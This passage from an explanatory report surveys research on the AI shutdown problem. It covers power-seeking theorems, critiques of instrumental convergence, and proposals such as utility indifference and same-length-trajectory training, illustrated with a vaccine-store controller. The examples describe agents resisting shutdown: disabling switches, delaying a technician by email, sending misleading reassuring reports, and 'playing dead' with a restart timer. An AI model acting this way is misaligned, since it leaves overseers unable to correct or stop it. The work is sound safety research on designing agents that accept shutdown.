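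Later work used the idea more cautiously. *Adapting Surprise Minimizing Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Transactive Control* (2021) added a reward for avoiding surprise, with a weight of 0.12, to the main reward of an agent that sets energy prices, and energy use in the simulation became steadier. *Surprise-Adaptive Intrinsic Motivation for Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning* (2024) lets an agent switch between seeking and avoiding surprise. The agent favours whichever moves the level of disorder furthest from what random actions would produce, so it is rewarded for control whether it raises or lowers disorder.

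### When people are worth controlling

The technician accounts for only a tenth of the total in the store's list of hazards, so the agent would probably leave the technician alone at first and work on the power supply. But fixing the power supply makes the remaining hazards more important. The next table shows how many points the agent would gain by making sure the technician never switches it off.

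| Other hazards | Hazard from the technician | Gain at γ = 0.99 | Gain at γ = 0.9999 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0009 | 0.0001 | 0.8 | 91 |
| 0.0001 | 0.0001 | 1.0 | 1,667 |
| 0.0001 | 0.00001 | 0.1 | 238 |

In the first row, something else will probably ruin the vials before long, so preventing shutdown adds little time. In the second row, a battery and a spare compressor have removed most of the other hazards. The technician is no more likely to switch the agent off, but preventing shutdown is worth 18 times as much at the longer horizon. Making a store more reliable can therefore give its agent a stronger reason to control people, if the improvements don't protect the vials when the agent is off.

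The last row adds a backup that saves the vials in nine out of ten shutdowns. This cuts the gain to about a seventh at the longer horizon and a tenth at the shorter one. The backup would also help when the agent's software crashes, whereas influencing the technician addresses only one cause. A local buffer usually takes fewer resources when it covers many causes and when influencing people would take a lot.

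An email uses almost no resources, however, so resource use alone may not favour the buffer. With the earlier 5-point penalty for tampering, the agent at γ = 0.99 would leave the technician alone in all three cases, while the agent at γ = 0.9999 would tamper in all three. To bring the latter's gain from tampering below 5 points, the backup would have to save the vials in more than about 499 out of 500 shutdowns. At γ = 0.999, saving them in 19 out of 20 would be enough.

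People also keep the store running. Suppose the technician's repairs hold the compressor's hazard rate at 0.0003, and without them it would be 0.0008. Keeping the technician out would remove a hazard of 0.0001 but add one of 0.0005, so the agent does better if the visits continue. It still has reason to prevent the technician from reaching for the switch. It could do that by reporting that everything is fine, which is harder for staff to notice than a locked door.

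## Applying the power-seeking theorems to a maintenance objective

The reasons to resist shutdown described so far come from arithmetic about one vaccine store. Several researchers have tried to prove more generally that most agents of some broad kind avoid shutdown. Many of these proofs count how many possible reward functions would favour staying on. A designer who has already written "keep the store between 2 and 8 °C" has only one reward function, so the counts give only a prior, an estimate made before looking at the details of that design.

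### Power as average attainable value

In *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) studied Markov decision processes with finitely many states and actions. They proved what optimal policies tend to have in common as the reward function varies.

They treat power as the ability to achieve many different goals. If *B*(*s*) is the highest expected discounted score that an agent can get from state *s*, and *R*(*s*) is the reward for being in *s* now, then

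POWER(*s*) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × average of [*B*(*s*) − *R*(*s*)],

where the average runs over many reward functions. Subtracting *R*(*s*) leaves out a reward that the agent can no longer affect, and the factor in front turns a discounted total into an amount per step.

Suppose each state's reward is drawn independently and uniformly between 0 and 1. An agent that is off stays in one state forever, so it averages 0.5 per step. A running agent that can move at once to any of three states and stay there will choose the one with the highest reward, which averages 0.75. The agent therefore has more power when it is running than when it is off.

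An agent that can hold the vaccine store at 5, 10 or 15 °C has the same advantage, but only 5 °C is useful to it. POWER averages over goals that this agent doesn't have. POWER can also be a poor predictor of what most agents would do, because a few goals with very large gains can raise the average. Turner and colleagues give an example in which seeking power is a detour for most reward functions.

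### Rearranging the rewards

The comparison depends on which reward functions are averaged. For example, if they reward only being off, then being off gives the most power. To avoid relying on one choice, Turner and colleagues take any reward function and rearrange its rewards among the states. They say that a claim holds for "most" reward functions if, for every reward function, at least as many of its rearrangements favour the claim as oppose it.

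Corollary 6.14, the result on shutdown, covers agents that maximise average reward over endless time. Such agents tend not to settle permanently in any particular state if they could settle in another one instead. The proof takes a reward function that makes shutdown strictly the best choice and swaps the reward for being off with the reward for a running state where the agent could stay forever. That running state is now strictly better than being off. Each arrangement of rewards that favours shutdown has its own partner that favours staying on, so the arrangements that favour shutdown can never be the majority.

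An agent can pass through an ordinary state without settling there, but it can't leave a permanent off state, so the only way to avoid settling in the off state is never to enter it. In Pac-Man, for example, turning left into a ghost ends the game, while turning right leaves thousands of possible outcomes. Turning right is best on average for most reward functions, even though most of them don't resemble the game's own score.

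A maintenance task meets some of these assumptions. Rounding temperatures to the nearest degree makes the number of states finite. The corollary also requires the agent to see the whole state, but the vaccine agent may not know whether a technician is on the way. The "off" state must also lead only to itself, which is false if the agent is off only for a 24-hour repair.

Most designers will also use a discount factor rather than an endless average. Turner and colleagues proved a separate result that holds for every discount factor, but it requires the agent's options to match more closely. For the swap to work here, the agent must be able to reach some lasting running state as quickly as it can reach the off state. An agent whose store is at 9 °C and needs four hours of cooling to reach 5 °C doesn't meet this condition, although it would if it could hold the store at 9 °C.

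### A count with four end states

Suppose the agent can choose among four end states for the store. It can keep running and hold the store at 5, 10 or 15 °C, or it can shut down permanently and let the store settle at the room's 20 °C. Each hour in range scores 1 and each hour out of range scores 0, including hours after shutdown, and the agent maximises its average score. The designer doesn't yet know which end states the tolerance band will cover and treats every placement of the band as equally likely. The store's figures are again illustrative.

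| End states in range | Possible placements | Shutdown avoided | Tied | Shutdown chosen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 6 | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| 3 | 4 | 1 | 3 | 0 |

If the band covers one of the four end states, the agent chooses shutdown only in the placement where that state is "off". If the band covers two, half the placements include "off". In those placements, the other in-range state is a running one that scores equally well, so the agent has no preference between the two. If the band covers three, the agent has a reason to avoid shutdown only in the one placement that leaves "off" out of range.

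Turner and colleagues' definition of "most" ignores ties, so the bottom row satisfies their corollary with one placement that favours staying on and none that favours shutdown. Maintenance objectives produce many ties because every in-range hour earns the same score. The corollary can therefore hold for such an objective even if the agent seldom has a reason to resist shutdown.

The real store's band is 2 to 8 °C, so only "running at 5 °C" is in range and the agent is certain to avoid shutdown, rather than having a 3 in 4 probability of doing so. If a perfect backup holds the store at 5 °C after shutdown, "off" is also in range and the agent is indifferent. Turner and colleagues point out that their results apply to individual reward functions, but only in the sense that most rearrangements of a given function favour staying on. The function itself may be an exception. They also acknowledge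 that some arrangements may be more likely than others, since designers try to write good reward functions.

The prior also changes if the designer counts only realistic bands. The six placements with two states in range include one that covers 5 and 15 °C but not 10 °C, which no ordinary tolerance band would do. If the band must be unbroken, the agent avoids shutdown in two of the three placements with two states in range, up from a half, and in one of the two placements with three states in range, up from a quarter. These shares rise because 20 °C is at the edge of the scale.

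The result also depends on how the modeller divides up the off state. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad (2026) imagines replacing the single shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states that the agent can move between but never leave. With enough states in Dreamland, the same kind of counting favours going there. Suppose the controller's screen in the vaccine store can show nine different pictures after shutdown, and the model treats each as a separate end state. With three running states and one state in range, the agent now chooses shutdown in 9 of 12 placements.

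Thorstad uses this example to pose a dilemma. If agents would go to Dreamland, designers have an easy way to make them safe. If a sophisticated agent would see that Dreamland's states are all much the same, the number of states is weak evidence about shutdown too. An agent with a maintenance objective would treat them as the same, because the picture on the screen doesn't affect the temperature. The designer should therefore count only end states that the objective scores differently. This example has two kinds, in range and out of range, so the designer only has to check which kind "off" belongs to.

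### Small differences break the ties

Exact ties are rare in practice. The electricity the agent uses while running might lower the score slightly, or the agent might hold the temperature slightly better than the backup does. The next table shows how often the agent stays on in the four-state count once something breaks the ties.

| End states in range | Running loses a little | Small random errors | Running gains a little |
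|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| 2 | 50% | 75% | 100% |
| 3 | 25% | 75% | 100% |

For the middle column, suppose the agent's estimate for each end state has a small random error, equally likely to favour any of them. With two states in range, "off" is one of them in half the placements and looks better in half of those, so the agent goes off a quarter of the time. With three in range, "off" is included in three quarters of the placements and looks best in a third of those, again a quarter. So with unbiased errors the agent stays on 3 times in 4, as in the single-state count, however many end states the band covers.

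A small consistent difference matters much more, and can move the share that stays on anywhere from 25% to 100%. In versions (d) and (e) of the refrigerator, for example, changing the backup's in-range share from 98% to 99.5% reversed the incentive.

This makes indifference a fragile basis for safety. *Quantifying Stability of Non-Power-Seeking in Artificial Agents* (Gunter, Liokumovich and Krakovna, 2024) examines when an agent that accepts shutdown will still do so after a small change to its setting. Suppose every policy that scores within some margin ε of the best one reaches shutdown in fewer than *N* steps on average. The paper proves that, in a similar enough setting, every policy within ε/2 of the best one reaches shutdown in fewer than *N* + 1 steps on average, unless it "plays dead".

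If shutting down and staying on score equally, the starting condition fails, because a policy that never shuts down scores as well as the best one. To use the result, the designer needs to make shutting down score clearly higher. For a standing task, this advantage should apply only after staff ask the agent to stop, since nobody wants it to shut down before then.

Playing dead means moving to a state that looks much like shutdown but that the agent can leave. The vaccine agent could do this by stopping its compressor and its log while leaving a timer on to restart the agent. A test that checks only whether the compressor has stopped would miss this. Gunter and colleagues showed that even a tiny change can create such a state and invalidate the guarantee.

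### Agents that don't maximise

Turner and colleagues assumed that the agent finds the best policy, which trained agents rarely do. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) drops this assumption. It covers any decision procedure with an adjustable input, such as a utility function, which assigns a value to each outcome. The procedure is retargetable from one set of outcomes, A, to another, B, if every input that makes it favour A can be rearranged to make it favour B.

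Suppose *n* different rearrangements each turn every input that favours A into one that favours B, and no two of them ever produce the same new input. Each input that favours A then has *n* partners of its own that favour B. So among the rearrangements of any input, at least *n* times as many favour B as favour A.

Turner and Tadepalli illustrate this with a Pac-Man game that can end with the ghost, a cherry or an apple. There are six ways to assign the utilities 10, 5 and 0 to these endings. The ghost gets 10 in two of them and a fruit gets 10 in the other four, so an agent that picks the ending with the highest utility avoids the ghost in two thirds of cases. An agent that picks the ending with the lowest utility avoids the ghost equally often.

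The proof covers any procedure whose choice depends only on the expected utilities of the outcomes, including a satisficer, which accepts any option above a threshold. If a satisficer in the four-state count picks at random among the in-range end states, it ends up running three quarters of the time, averaged over all placements of the band. This holds whether the band covers one, two or three states. In the real store with no backup, the satisficer stays on because running is its only acceptable option. With a perfect backup, it has an even chance of switching off.

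A procedure that always picks the ghost, whatever the utilities, isn't retargetable. A thermostat isn't retargetable in the relevant sense either, since no change to its set point would make it protect its plug. An agent can also fail to be retargetable because it isn't capable enough. In the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge*, DQN, an early deep learning algorithm, never learned to leave the first room, so changing its rewards couldn't get it to go to another one. A later algorithm, Go-Explore, explores well enough that Turner and Tadepalli expect it to be highly retargetable.

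They speculate that better training methods will generally be more retargetable, because people want methods that can teach many different tasks. A new version of the vaccine store's agent could therefore begin to resist shutdown even if nobody changed its objective. The old version might never have discovered that an email could delay the technician.

It also matters whether the procedure is retargetable over outcomes or only over immediate actions. Suppose an agent in *Montezuma's Revenge* has five possible actions and will die unless it first goes down the ladder. If the input determines only which action it takes first, the agent dies under most inputs, because four of the five actions are fatal. If the input determines which later outcome it pursues, the agent goes down the ladder and survives under most inputs. Turner and Tadepalli regard agents that are retargetable only over actions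 as less worrying, but also less useful. Agents trained to look only one step ahead are closest to this kind.

### Goals that fit the training record

Designers don't pick reward functions at random, and training is supposed to shape what the agent wants. Krakovna and Kramar (2023) tried to account for this in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*. They assume that the agent learns a goal, written as a reward function, which may differ from the one used in training. A goal is training-compatible if the agent acts optimally for it in every situation it met during training.

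Several goals can fit the same behavior in training. In the video game CoinRun, an agent learned to reach a coin that was always at the end of the level, so its training was compatible with both "reach the coin" and "reach the end." When researchers moved the coin, the agent ignored it and ran to the end.

Krakovna and Kramar then put the agent in a new state where one action shuts it down for good. They assume that none of the states it can reach from there appeared in training, so rearranging the rewards for those states leaves the goal training-compatible. They also assume that no reward is negative and that the off state gives its reward only once. A running state the agent can keep returning to gives its reward on every visit.

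Let *V* be the discounted number of visits the agent can expect to make to such a running state. If shutdown is the best choice, the reward for being off is at least *V* times the reward for the running state, so when *V* is more than 1, the off state has the larger reward. If the two rewards are swapped, shutdown is no longer the best choice, because the running state now provides the larger reward *V* times, while shutdown provides the smaller one once.

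If *n* running states have a *V* above 1, then for every goal that leads the agent to choose shutdown, at least *n* goals lead it to avoid shutdown. Leaving ties aside, the agent therefore avoids shutdown under at least *n*/(*n* + 1) of the goals. In the four-state count, this scoring would remove the ties between running and shutting down, because an in-range running state would always score higher than an in-range off state. The agent would then avoid shutdown whenever the band covered two or more end states.

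A higher discount factor raises the share because more running states qualify. If the agent takes *m* steps to reach a state and then stays there, *V* = γ^(*m*−1)/(1 − γ). With γ = 0.5, only states one step away qualify. The limit rises to 22 steps with γ = 0.9 and 459 steps with γ = 0.99. If there is one such state at each distance, the guaranteed share that avoids shutdown rises from 50% to about 96% and then 99.8%.

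A maintenance objective may break the assumption about negative rewards, and this can reverse the effect of γ. Suppose the vaccine agent loses 1 point in the first hour after shutdown and nothing after that, but loses 0.01 points every hour it keeps running. The total discounted loss from running is 0.1 points at γ = 0.9, 1 point at γ = 0.99 and 10 points at γ = 0.999. The agent therefore prefers to stay on at γ = 0.9, is indifferent at γ = 0.99 and prefers shutdown at γ = 0.999.

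A standing task also breaks the assumption that the agent can't return to familiar states. After blocking a shutdown, the vaccine agent goes back to the ordinary cooling it did throughout training. The proof therefore doesn't apply, but its conclusion may still be true. If the agent learned that running earns 0.99 points an hour, staying on is worth 99 points at a discount factor of γ = 0.99. A one-time reward for shutting down would have to be more than 99 points to change the agent's choice.

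But we may not be able to tell from the training record whether the agent earns or loses points by running, since versions (b) and (c) of the refrigerator look the same while it runs. Krakovna and Kramar assume that rewards are never negative, which excludes version (b).

### Are all those goals equally likely?

Krakovna and Kramar turn a count of goals into a probability by assuming that the agent is equally likely to learn any training-compatible goal. Thorstad, in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, finds this implausible. Someone who comes across an unattended albino snake could steal it, kill it, use it to scare children or walk away. Listing more bad options doesn't make a decent person less likely to walk away, because that person has learned about theft and cruelty in general and needs no experience with albino snakes. Thorstad argues that leading AI systems also learn general features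 of situations and apply them to new ones.

In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad makes a related objection to Turner and colleagues. An agent acts on its own values, not on rearrangements of them. The count is informative only if the agent could easily have ended up with the rearranged values. That depends on training, which the theorem doesn't model.

These objections seem right about the probabilities. An agent that learned in one store that warm vials are bad won't assign a random value to warm vials in another. But good generalisation doesn't remove the reason to resist shutdown. If the agent has correctly learned that the vials matter at every hour, including after shutdown, and nothing else will cool them, it has the same incentive in every store as in version (a). To lack that incentive, it would also have to learn something about shutdown requests.

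Krakovna and Kramar say the random choice of goal is one of the simplifying assumptions they want later work to relax. Thorstad accepts a similar concern, that current training may give systems too little experience of shutdown requests. A designer can check this without any theorem by counting the shutdown requests in training and seeing whether some came in the middle of useful work.

### What a particular agent prefers

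Elliott Thornley's theorems don't count reward functions. The First Theorem in *The Shutdown Problem* starts from what one agent prefers and derives what it will do in a shutdown-influencing state, where its actions affect only the chance that someone presses the button. The agent can leave the button alone, try to prevent the press or try to cause it. Thornley assumes six things about the agent. As in the Third Theorem, its preferences are transitive and don't depend on what else is available. The other four assumptions are:

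- It predicts what would happen at the next step after each action, and uses this to choose.
- It doesn't care about interference with the button for its own sake.
- It is indifferent when probability merely shifts between options that it values equally.
- It prefers one option to another exactly when it prefers a higher chance of getting the first instead of the second. Thornley calls this Better Chances.

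Such an agent will reliably try to prevent the button press if it prefers what happens when the button stays unpressed, and to cause the press if it prefers what happens afterward. The proof treats each action as a gamble between these two results. Preventing the press gives the highest chance of staying on, so an agent that prefers to stay on chooses it by Better Chances. The same reasoning applies in reverse to an agent that prefers shutdown.

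In the earlier example, a technician has a 10% chance of turning the vaccine agent off for 24 hours. Suppose the agent can either disable the switch or send a message that makes the shutdown certain.

| Scoring rule | Prevent | Leave alone | Cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| (a) Penalties continue after shutdown | −0.24 | −2.62 | −24 |
| (b) Penalties stop at shutdown | −0.24 | −0.22 | 0 |

The value of leaving the switch alone always falls between the values of the other two options, so it is never the best choice unless the agent is indifferent. An agent that maximises its expected total score automatically meets most of the six conditions. The condition a designer can most easily break is indifference to interference, for example by using the 5-point tampering penalty.

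Thornley doubts that training an agent to dislike interfering with its shutdown button can provide real assurance. Engineers can't yet predict or explain the behaviour of AI systems well, and interference is hard to define, so they would struggle to know whether the dislike was general and strong enough. In the vaccine store, a penalty for disabling the remote switch wouldn't apply if the agent wrote a reassuring report that persuaded the technician not to use the switch.

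Thornley's Second Theorem concerns how often an agent will have any preference about shutdown. It assumes that preferences are transitive, complete and independent of the other options. If such an agent has no preference between X and Y, completeness implies that it is indifferent between them. Transitivity then implies that if it prefers something to X, it also prefers that to Y, and if it likes something less than X, it also likes that less than Y.

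Suppose an agent discovers facts and can have a short run or a long run, each with 0 to 5 facts. Between runs of the same length, it prefers the one with more facts. There are 36 ways to pair a short run with a long one. The agent can be indifferent between a given short run and at most one long run, because if there were two, it would also be indifferent between those two long runs, even though one has more facts. So the agent is indifferent in at most 6 pairs. In each of the other 30 or more, it prefers either the short run or the long one.

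Maintenance objectives can partly escape this result. For example, an agent storing vaccines might lose no points at any of six steady temperatures between 2 and 8 °C, whether it runs for a day or is shut down and a perfect backup holds the temperature. All 36 pairs of a running outcome and a shutdown outcome are then ties. Thornley expects a less discriminating agent to be much less useful, but an agent that treats 3 °C and 7 °C as equally good is perfectly useful for storing vaccines. This is probably the best formal argument that set-point goals are safer than open-ended ones.

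However, a real agent chooses between options that each give some chance of staying in range. If it distinguishes between six levels of reliability, they work like the six numbers of facts, and it will again have a preference in at least 30 of the 36 pairs. If it instead treats every chance above 95% as equally good, it violates Better Chances. Suppose one option has a 96% chance of success and another has 90%. A 9-in-10 chance of getting the better option, and otherwise the worse one, gives 95.4% overall, which this agent considers as good as getting the better option for certain. The First Theorem doesn't apply to such an agent, though it might still happen to pick an action that prevents shutdown, as Turner and Tadepalli's satisficers can.

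### When someone asks the agent to stop

Thorstad accepts the First Theorem's proof but argues that it leaves out an important distinction between unconditional and conditional preferences. A dog may unconditionally prefer eating something disgusting to dropping it, yet prefer dropping it if its owner says so. In Thornley's setting, the agent decides what to do about the button without anyone first asking it to shut down.

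A request could change the agent's choice in two ways. It is evidence that something has gone wrong, so the agent may expect worse results from staying on. And an agent that cares about respecting people's wishes would no longer be indifferent to blocking the button, because doing so would now mean disobeying someone.

Whether the evidence leads the agent to prefer shutdown depends heavily on the backup. Over 100 hours, the vaccine agent expects to lose 1 point if it keeps running, or 2 points if it shuts down and the 98% backup takes over. Suppose a request makes it suspect the faulty sensor from the earlier example, which would raise the loss from running to 40 points. It then prefers shutdown if it puts the chance of that fault above about 2.6%. Without a backup, shutdown would lose 100 points, so the agent prefers to keep running even if it is certain that the sensor is faulty.

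If staff want to switch the agent off because they have bought a cheaper one, their request isn't evidence about the sensor, and an agent that counts only temperature has no reason to change its plan. Thorstad's point about respect for people's wishes applies here only if the agent's objective or training includes such respect. A language model may well have learned some of it, but a controller that plans with only a temperature score has not.

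A defender of the First Theorem can also reply that the shutdown-influencing state might come after the request. The agent's beliefs and preferences would then already reflect the request, and the theorem would predict what the agent does. On this reading, Thorstad has shown that a request may change the agent's preference, but the agent still acts on whatever preference it has. Thorstad also notes that Neth (2025) disputes the idea of relying on agents to treat human requests as evidence.

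### From avoiding shutdown to disempowering people

Even proof that an agent tends to avoid shutdown would fall far short of showing that it would cause a catastrophe. Thorstad separates the claim that power would help an agent reach its goal from the claim that the agent will pursue power. Money would help most people, yet few would rob a bank even if they could get away with it, because they also care about other things. Thorstad argues that the theorems don't establish the further claim that agents would pursue power to the point of permanently disempowering humanity.

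Turner and colleagues conjectured that when γ is close to 1, the best policies tend to gather resources at the expense of other agents. They didn't prove this, and wrote that they don't yet formally understand whether or when seeking power takes it away from others. Their definition of power is compatible with harmless goals, since an agent could seek a better position from which to help people or drink green tea.

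Thorstad also thinks that avoiding shutdown has a different role in the argument, which is to answer the objection that people could simply switch off a dangerous agent. This answer assumes the agent is already dangerous for some other reason, which still needs to be explained.

Other philosophers have also questioned the step. Thorstad reports Gallow's argument that disempowering people might leave an agent with fewer options, since it would have fewer others to interact with. A tendency to keep some options open is also weaker than a drive to keep as many as possible. Thorstad lists Sharadin (2025) and Southan and colleagues as other critics of instrumental convergence.

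The best reply is that a maintenance objective may lack the other values that stop people from robbing banks. A score that counts only temperature includes no penalty for harming the technician. Turner and colleagues add that even designers who try to write a good reward function may find it hard to avoid rewarding harmful power-seeking.

Even an agent without scruples doesn't necessarily gain from extreme control. At γ = 0.99 in version (a), avoiding a permanent shutdown is worth 99 points, so taking over the whole building to avoid one isn't worthwhile if it loses 200 points. The agent has even less reason to take over if an email would prevent the shutdown. The risk is greater when the agent's score is an average over unlimited time, or when the agent already controls something many people depend on.

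### Assumptions to check for a given design

Before applying any of these theorems, a designer can go through the following questions.

1. Does the score continue after shutdown, and can it be negative? Krakovna and Kramar's result needs rewards of zero or more and a single reward for going off.
2. Is shutdown permanent? Turner and colleagues' corollary doesn't cover a repair after which someone turns the agent back on.
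3. Is the off state in range, and how reliably? If the objective is already fixed, this question replaces the count over possible tolerance bands.
4. Can the agent keep the store in range indefinitely? If its fuel will run out and nobody will deliver more, it has no in-range running state to settle in, and an endless average gives it no reason to stay on.
5. Does the agent prefer shutdown after a request by a clear margin, or is it merely indifferent? Small errors can turn a tie into a reason to resist.
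6. If engineers swap the scores of two outcomes in a simulation, does the agent change what it does about shutdown? If so, it is retargetable, even if it doesn't maximise anything.
7. Did training include shutdown requests, and could the agent learn from them whether being off is good or bad?
8. Does the agent lose points for interfering with its own shutdown, and does that cover indirect methods such as misleading reports?
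9. How much can the agent actually control, and how many points would it gain by controlling more? The theorems leave both of these open, and the amount of harm depends on them.

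## Designing the agent to accept shutdown

A designer can change how the agent values shutdown without changing the temperature score or the refrigerator. Researchers have proposed compensating the agent for the score it loses, training it to have no preference about how long it runs, keeping it unsure of its target, ranking shutdown instructions above everything else, and making shutdown the goal. In the comparisons below, penalties continue after shutdown, as in version (a), unless stated otherwise. The store's figures are again illustrative.

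### What accepting shutdown requires

An agent can switch off promptly when told to and still fail the people who told it. It may have hidden the fault that should have made them act sooner, or left the vials with nothing to cool them. Carey and Everitt (2023), in *Human Control*, define a standard that covers both failures, which they call shutdown instructability. It has three conditions:

- Obedience. If someone asks the agent to shut down, it does so with certainty, along with any other agents it has created.
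- Vigilance. The agent makes sure that people ask for shutdown whenever, given the information they have, they should expect a better result from shutdown than from letting it continue.
- Caution. Shutting the agent down gives people an expected result no worse than some neutral level, which counts as zero.

Outcomes here are scored by the person's utility, which may differ from the agent's own score. Carey and Everitt proved that if an agent meets all three conditions, the person's average utility is at least zero, the neutral level. When stopping is better than continuing, a vigilant person asks the agent to stop and an obedient agent does, so the person gets the value of stopping. In all other cases, continuing is at least as good as stopping. The average is therefore at least the value of always stopping, which caution requires to be zero or more.

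For the vaccine store, the neutral level could be the result of using a plain thermostat, which loses 2 points in 100 hours. If the thermostat remains as a backup, shutting the agent down meets the caution condition exactly. If the agent has rewired the compressor so that nothing else can run it, shutdown loses 100 points, 98 more than the condition allows. Without this condition, an agent could obey every request and still avoid shutdown by making itself indispensable, because staff would never have a good reason to ask for shutdown.

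The standard concerns behaviour and its consequences, so staff can test for it without knowing what goes on inside the program. Whether an agent meets it also depends on the people involved, since the same agent might pass with a nurse who reads the temperature log and fail with one who doesn't. Carey and Everitt acknowledge that the standard requires constant supervision and permits some manipulation if enough benefit comes with it. They also wrote in 2023 that no known algorithm gave agents an incentive to accept correction across all plausible toy examples.

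### Paying for the lost score

Stuart Armstrong proposed utility indifference in 2010, and Nate Soares and colleagues developed it in 2015. When someone tells the agent to shut down, this method adds points to its score equal to the gap between the on-score and the off-score, which is 23.76 points for a 24-hour shutdown with no backup. The vaccine agent then scores −0.24 whether it runs or is switched off, so it gains nothing by disabling the remote switch.

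The compensation has to match the loss exactly. If the designer fixes it at 23.76 points, it won't match when the repair takes more or less than a day.

| Expected length of shutdown | Score lost | Gap after the payment | Incentive |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 hours | 11.88 | −11.88 | Cause the shutdown |
| 24 hours | 23.76 | 0 | None |
| 30 hours | 29.70 | +5.94 | Prevent the shutdown |

An agent that expects a 12-hour repair could gain nearly 12 points by reporting a fault that doesn't exist. Even a gap of 0.01 points is enough to make it act if acting loses it no points. A penalty for interference can offset small errors in the payment, though. The earlier 5-point tampering penalty can't offset the full 23.76 points from a guaranteed shutdown, but it would be enough if the payment were accurate to within 5 points.

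The agent could instead calculate the payment from its own forecast when the instruction arrives. Any error in the forecast then affects the loss and the payment equally, so they still cancel. But the agent also gains nothing from a good handover. If a message to the nurse would reduce the loss during shutdown from 24 points to 2, the payment falls from 23.76 to 1.76 and the total is still −0.24, so the agent has no reason to send the message.

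The agent has no reason to maintain the switch either. Suppose the remote switch breaks, and repairing it means stopping the compressor long enough to lose 1 point. The agent expects a score of −0.24 whether or not anyone can switch it off, so the repair would only lower its score. It leaves the switch broken, and the technician later presses a button that does nothing. Carey and Everitt list this among the known faults of utility indifference. Such an agent may also lack any incentive to ensure it receives the right instruction, or to avoid creating helpers that resist shutdown.

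A later version, causal indifference, fixes some of these problems. The agent evaluates each plan as if something beyond its influence had set the shutdown instruction. Suppose it scores 10 points for being fully off after an instruction, and weights the cases with and without an instruction equally. Repairing the switch gains 5 points on average and loses 1, so the agent repairs it. For the same reason, it avoids creating helpers that would keep running.

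But causal indifference gives the agent no incentive to inform people properly. If the only effect of reporting a faulty sensor would be to make staff switch the agent off, reporting it doesn't change the agent's score, because the agent treats their instruction as already set. The agent can therefore meet the obedience condition even if staff never learn that they should ask it to shut down.

### Preferences only between runs of the same length

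Thornley's second and third theorems assume complete preferences, and he proposes training agents with incomplete ones. *Towards Shutdownable Agents* (Cullen, Garland and colleagues, including Thornley, 2026) describes the target as Preferences Only Between Same-Length Trajectories, or POST. The agent has preferences between many trajectories that end in shutdown after the same length of time, but none between trajectories of different lengths. "Preference" here refers only to behaviour. The agent prefers X to Y if it would always choose X, and lacks a preference if it would choose between them at random.

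Suppose the vaccine agent can run for either 24 or 240 hours. Among 240-hour runs, it always chooses one with 2 warm hours over one with 100. But it chooses at random between either of those and a 24-hour run with no warm hours. Thornley's second theorem rules out this pattern for complete preferences. The pattern makes POST less fragile than utility indifference, where slightly improving one option is enough to create a preference.

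An agent that chose at random whether to resist shutdown would be useless. In practice, though, an agent rarely chooses between lengths that are certain, because staff might switch it off tomorrow whatever it does. Thornley argues that, with some further conditions, POST leads to a rule for these cases called Neutrality, under which the agent never gives anything up just to make one length more likely than another.

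A stronger rule, Neutrality+, also covers choices that improve the result at some lengths and worsen it at others. For each possible length *l*, the agent works out the expected utility *u* of an option if the run turns out to have that length. It then adds these up and chooses X over Y if

Σ *u*(X | *l*) > Σ *u*(Y | *l*).

The formula leaves out how likely each length is under each option, so the agent acts as if nothing it did could change the chance of shutdown. Cullen and colleagues compare this to how a person might behave if they were certain they couldn't affect their chance of dying at each moment. The agent can still treat some lengths as more likely than others, as long as it treats those chances as fixed.

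### A run of 24 or 240 hours

Suppose staff might switch the vaccine agent off for good after 24 hours or let it run for 240, and its score counts all 240 hours either way. The agent can disable the remote switch or prepare a backup that would keep the store in range for 98% of the hours after shutdown. Either action lowers its score by 1 point.

| Action | Score if it runs 24 hours | Score if it runs 240 hours | Sum |
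|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | −216.24 | −2.40 | −218.64 |
| Disable the switch | −217.24 | −3.40 | −220.64 |
| Prepare the backup | −5.56 | −3.40 | −8.96 |

Disabling the switch makes the score worse at both lengths, so an agent that follows Neutrality+ doesn't disable it. The agent prepares the backup instead, because that option has by far the highest sum. An ordinary maximiser would disable the switch. If it saw an even chance of early shutdown and could reduce that chance to zero, it would expect a score of −3.40 from disabling the switch, −4.48 from preparing the backup and −109.32 from doing nothing.

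If its score counts the hours after shutdown, an agent with same-length preferences still has a reason to protect the vials but no longer has a reason to stay on. If scoring stopped at shutdown, preparing the backup would lose the agent 1 point at either trajectory length, so it would leave the vials to spoil. A trajectory ends at shutdown, so the designer has to include the later hours in the trajectory's value, for example by scoring a forecast of how long the store will stay cold.

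The designer also has to decide what ends a trajectory. If the agent treats a 24-hour repair as a pause in one long run, the runs with and without the repair have the same length, and the agent prefers the one without it by 23.76 points when there is no backup. POST does not stop the agent from resisting that repair. So every switch-off has to end the trajectory, even if someone will turn the agent back on the next day.

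An agent that ignores its effect on the chance of shutdown can also be reckless. Suppose a very noisy compressor setting improves the score by 0.1 points at both lengths but raises the chance of early shutdown from 1% to 99%. The agent uses the noisy setting, which loses about 210 points on average if there is no backup. Staff can still switch the agent off and retrain it to take noise into account, which they might not be able to do with an agent that resists, but the vials will have warmed by then.

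### Training agents to choose lengths at random

*Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice* (Thornley, Roman and colleagues, 2024) introduced a training reward for this purpose called Discounted Reward for Same-Length Trajectories (DReST). The agent repeats a task several times, and a trajectory length earns less reward the more often the agent has already chosen it. The agent can't observe or remember its earlier choices, so it can't alternate between lengths, and its best policy is to choose one at random.

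In the experiments, agents move around a small grid and collect coins. A run ends after a set number of steps unless the agent steps on a button that delays shutdown. On repetition *i*, collecting a coin worth *c* earns

λ^(*a* − (*i* − 1)/*k*) × *c*/*m*,

where λ is a constant between 0 and 1, *a* is how many times the agent has already chosen this length, *k* is the number of available lengths, and *m* is the most that the agent could collect in a run of this length. Take λ = 0.9, two lengths, and an agent that chose the long run on its first two attempts. A third long run has a multiplier of 0.9, while a short run has one of about 1.11. Dividing by *m* removes the advantage of a longer run, because the best short run and the best long run both earn 1 before the multiplier.

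Cullen and colleagues measure the results with two formulas. *L* is the length of the run, and *C* is the value of the coins collected, with later coins discounted:

Neutrality score = −Σ Pr(*L* = *l*) log₂ Pr(*L* = *l*)

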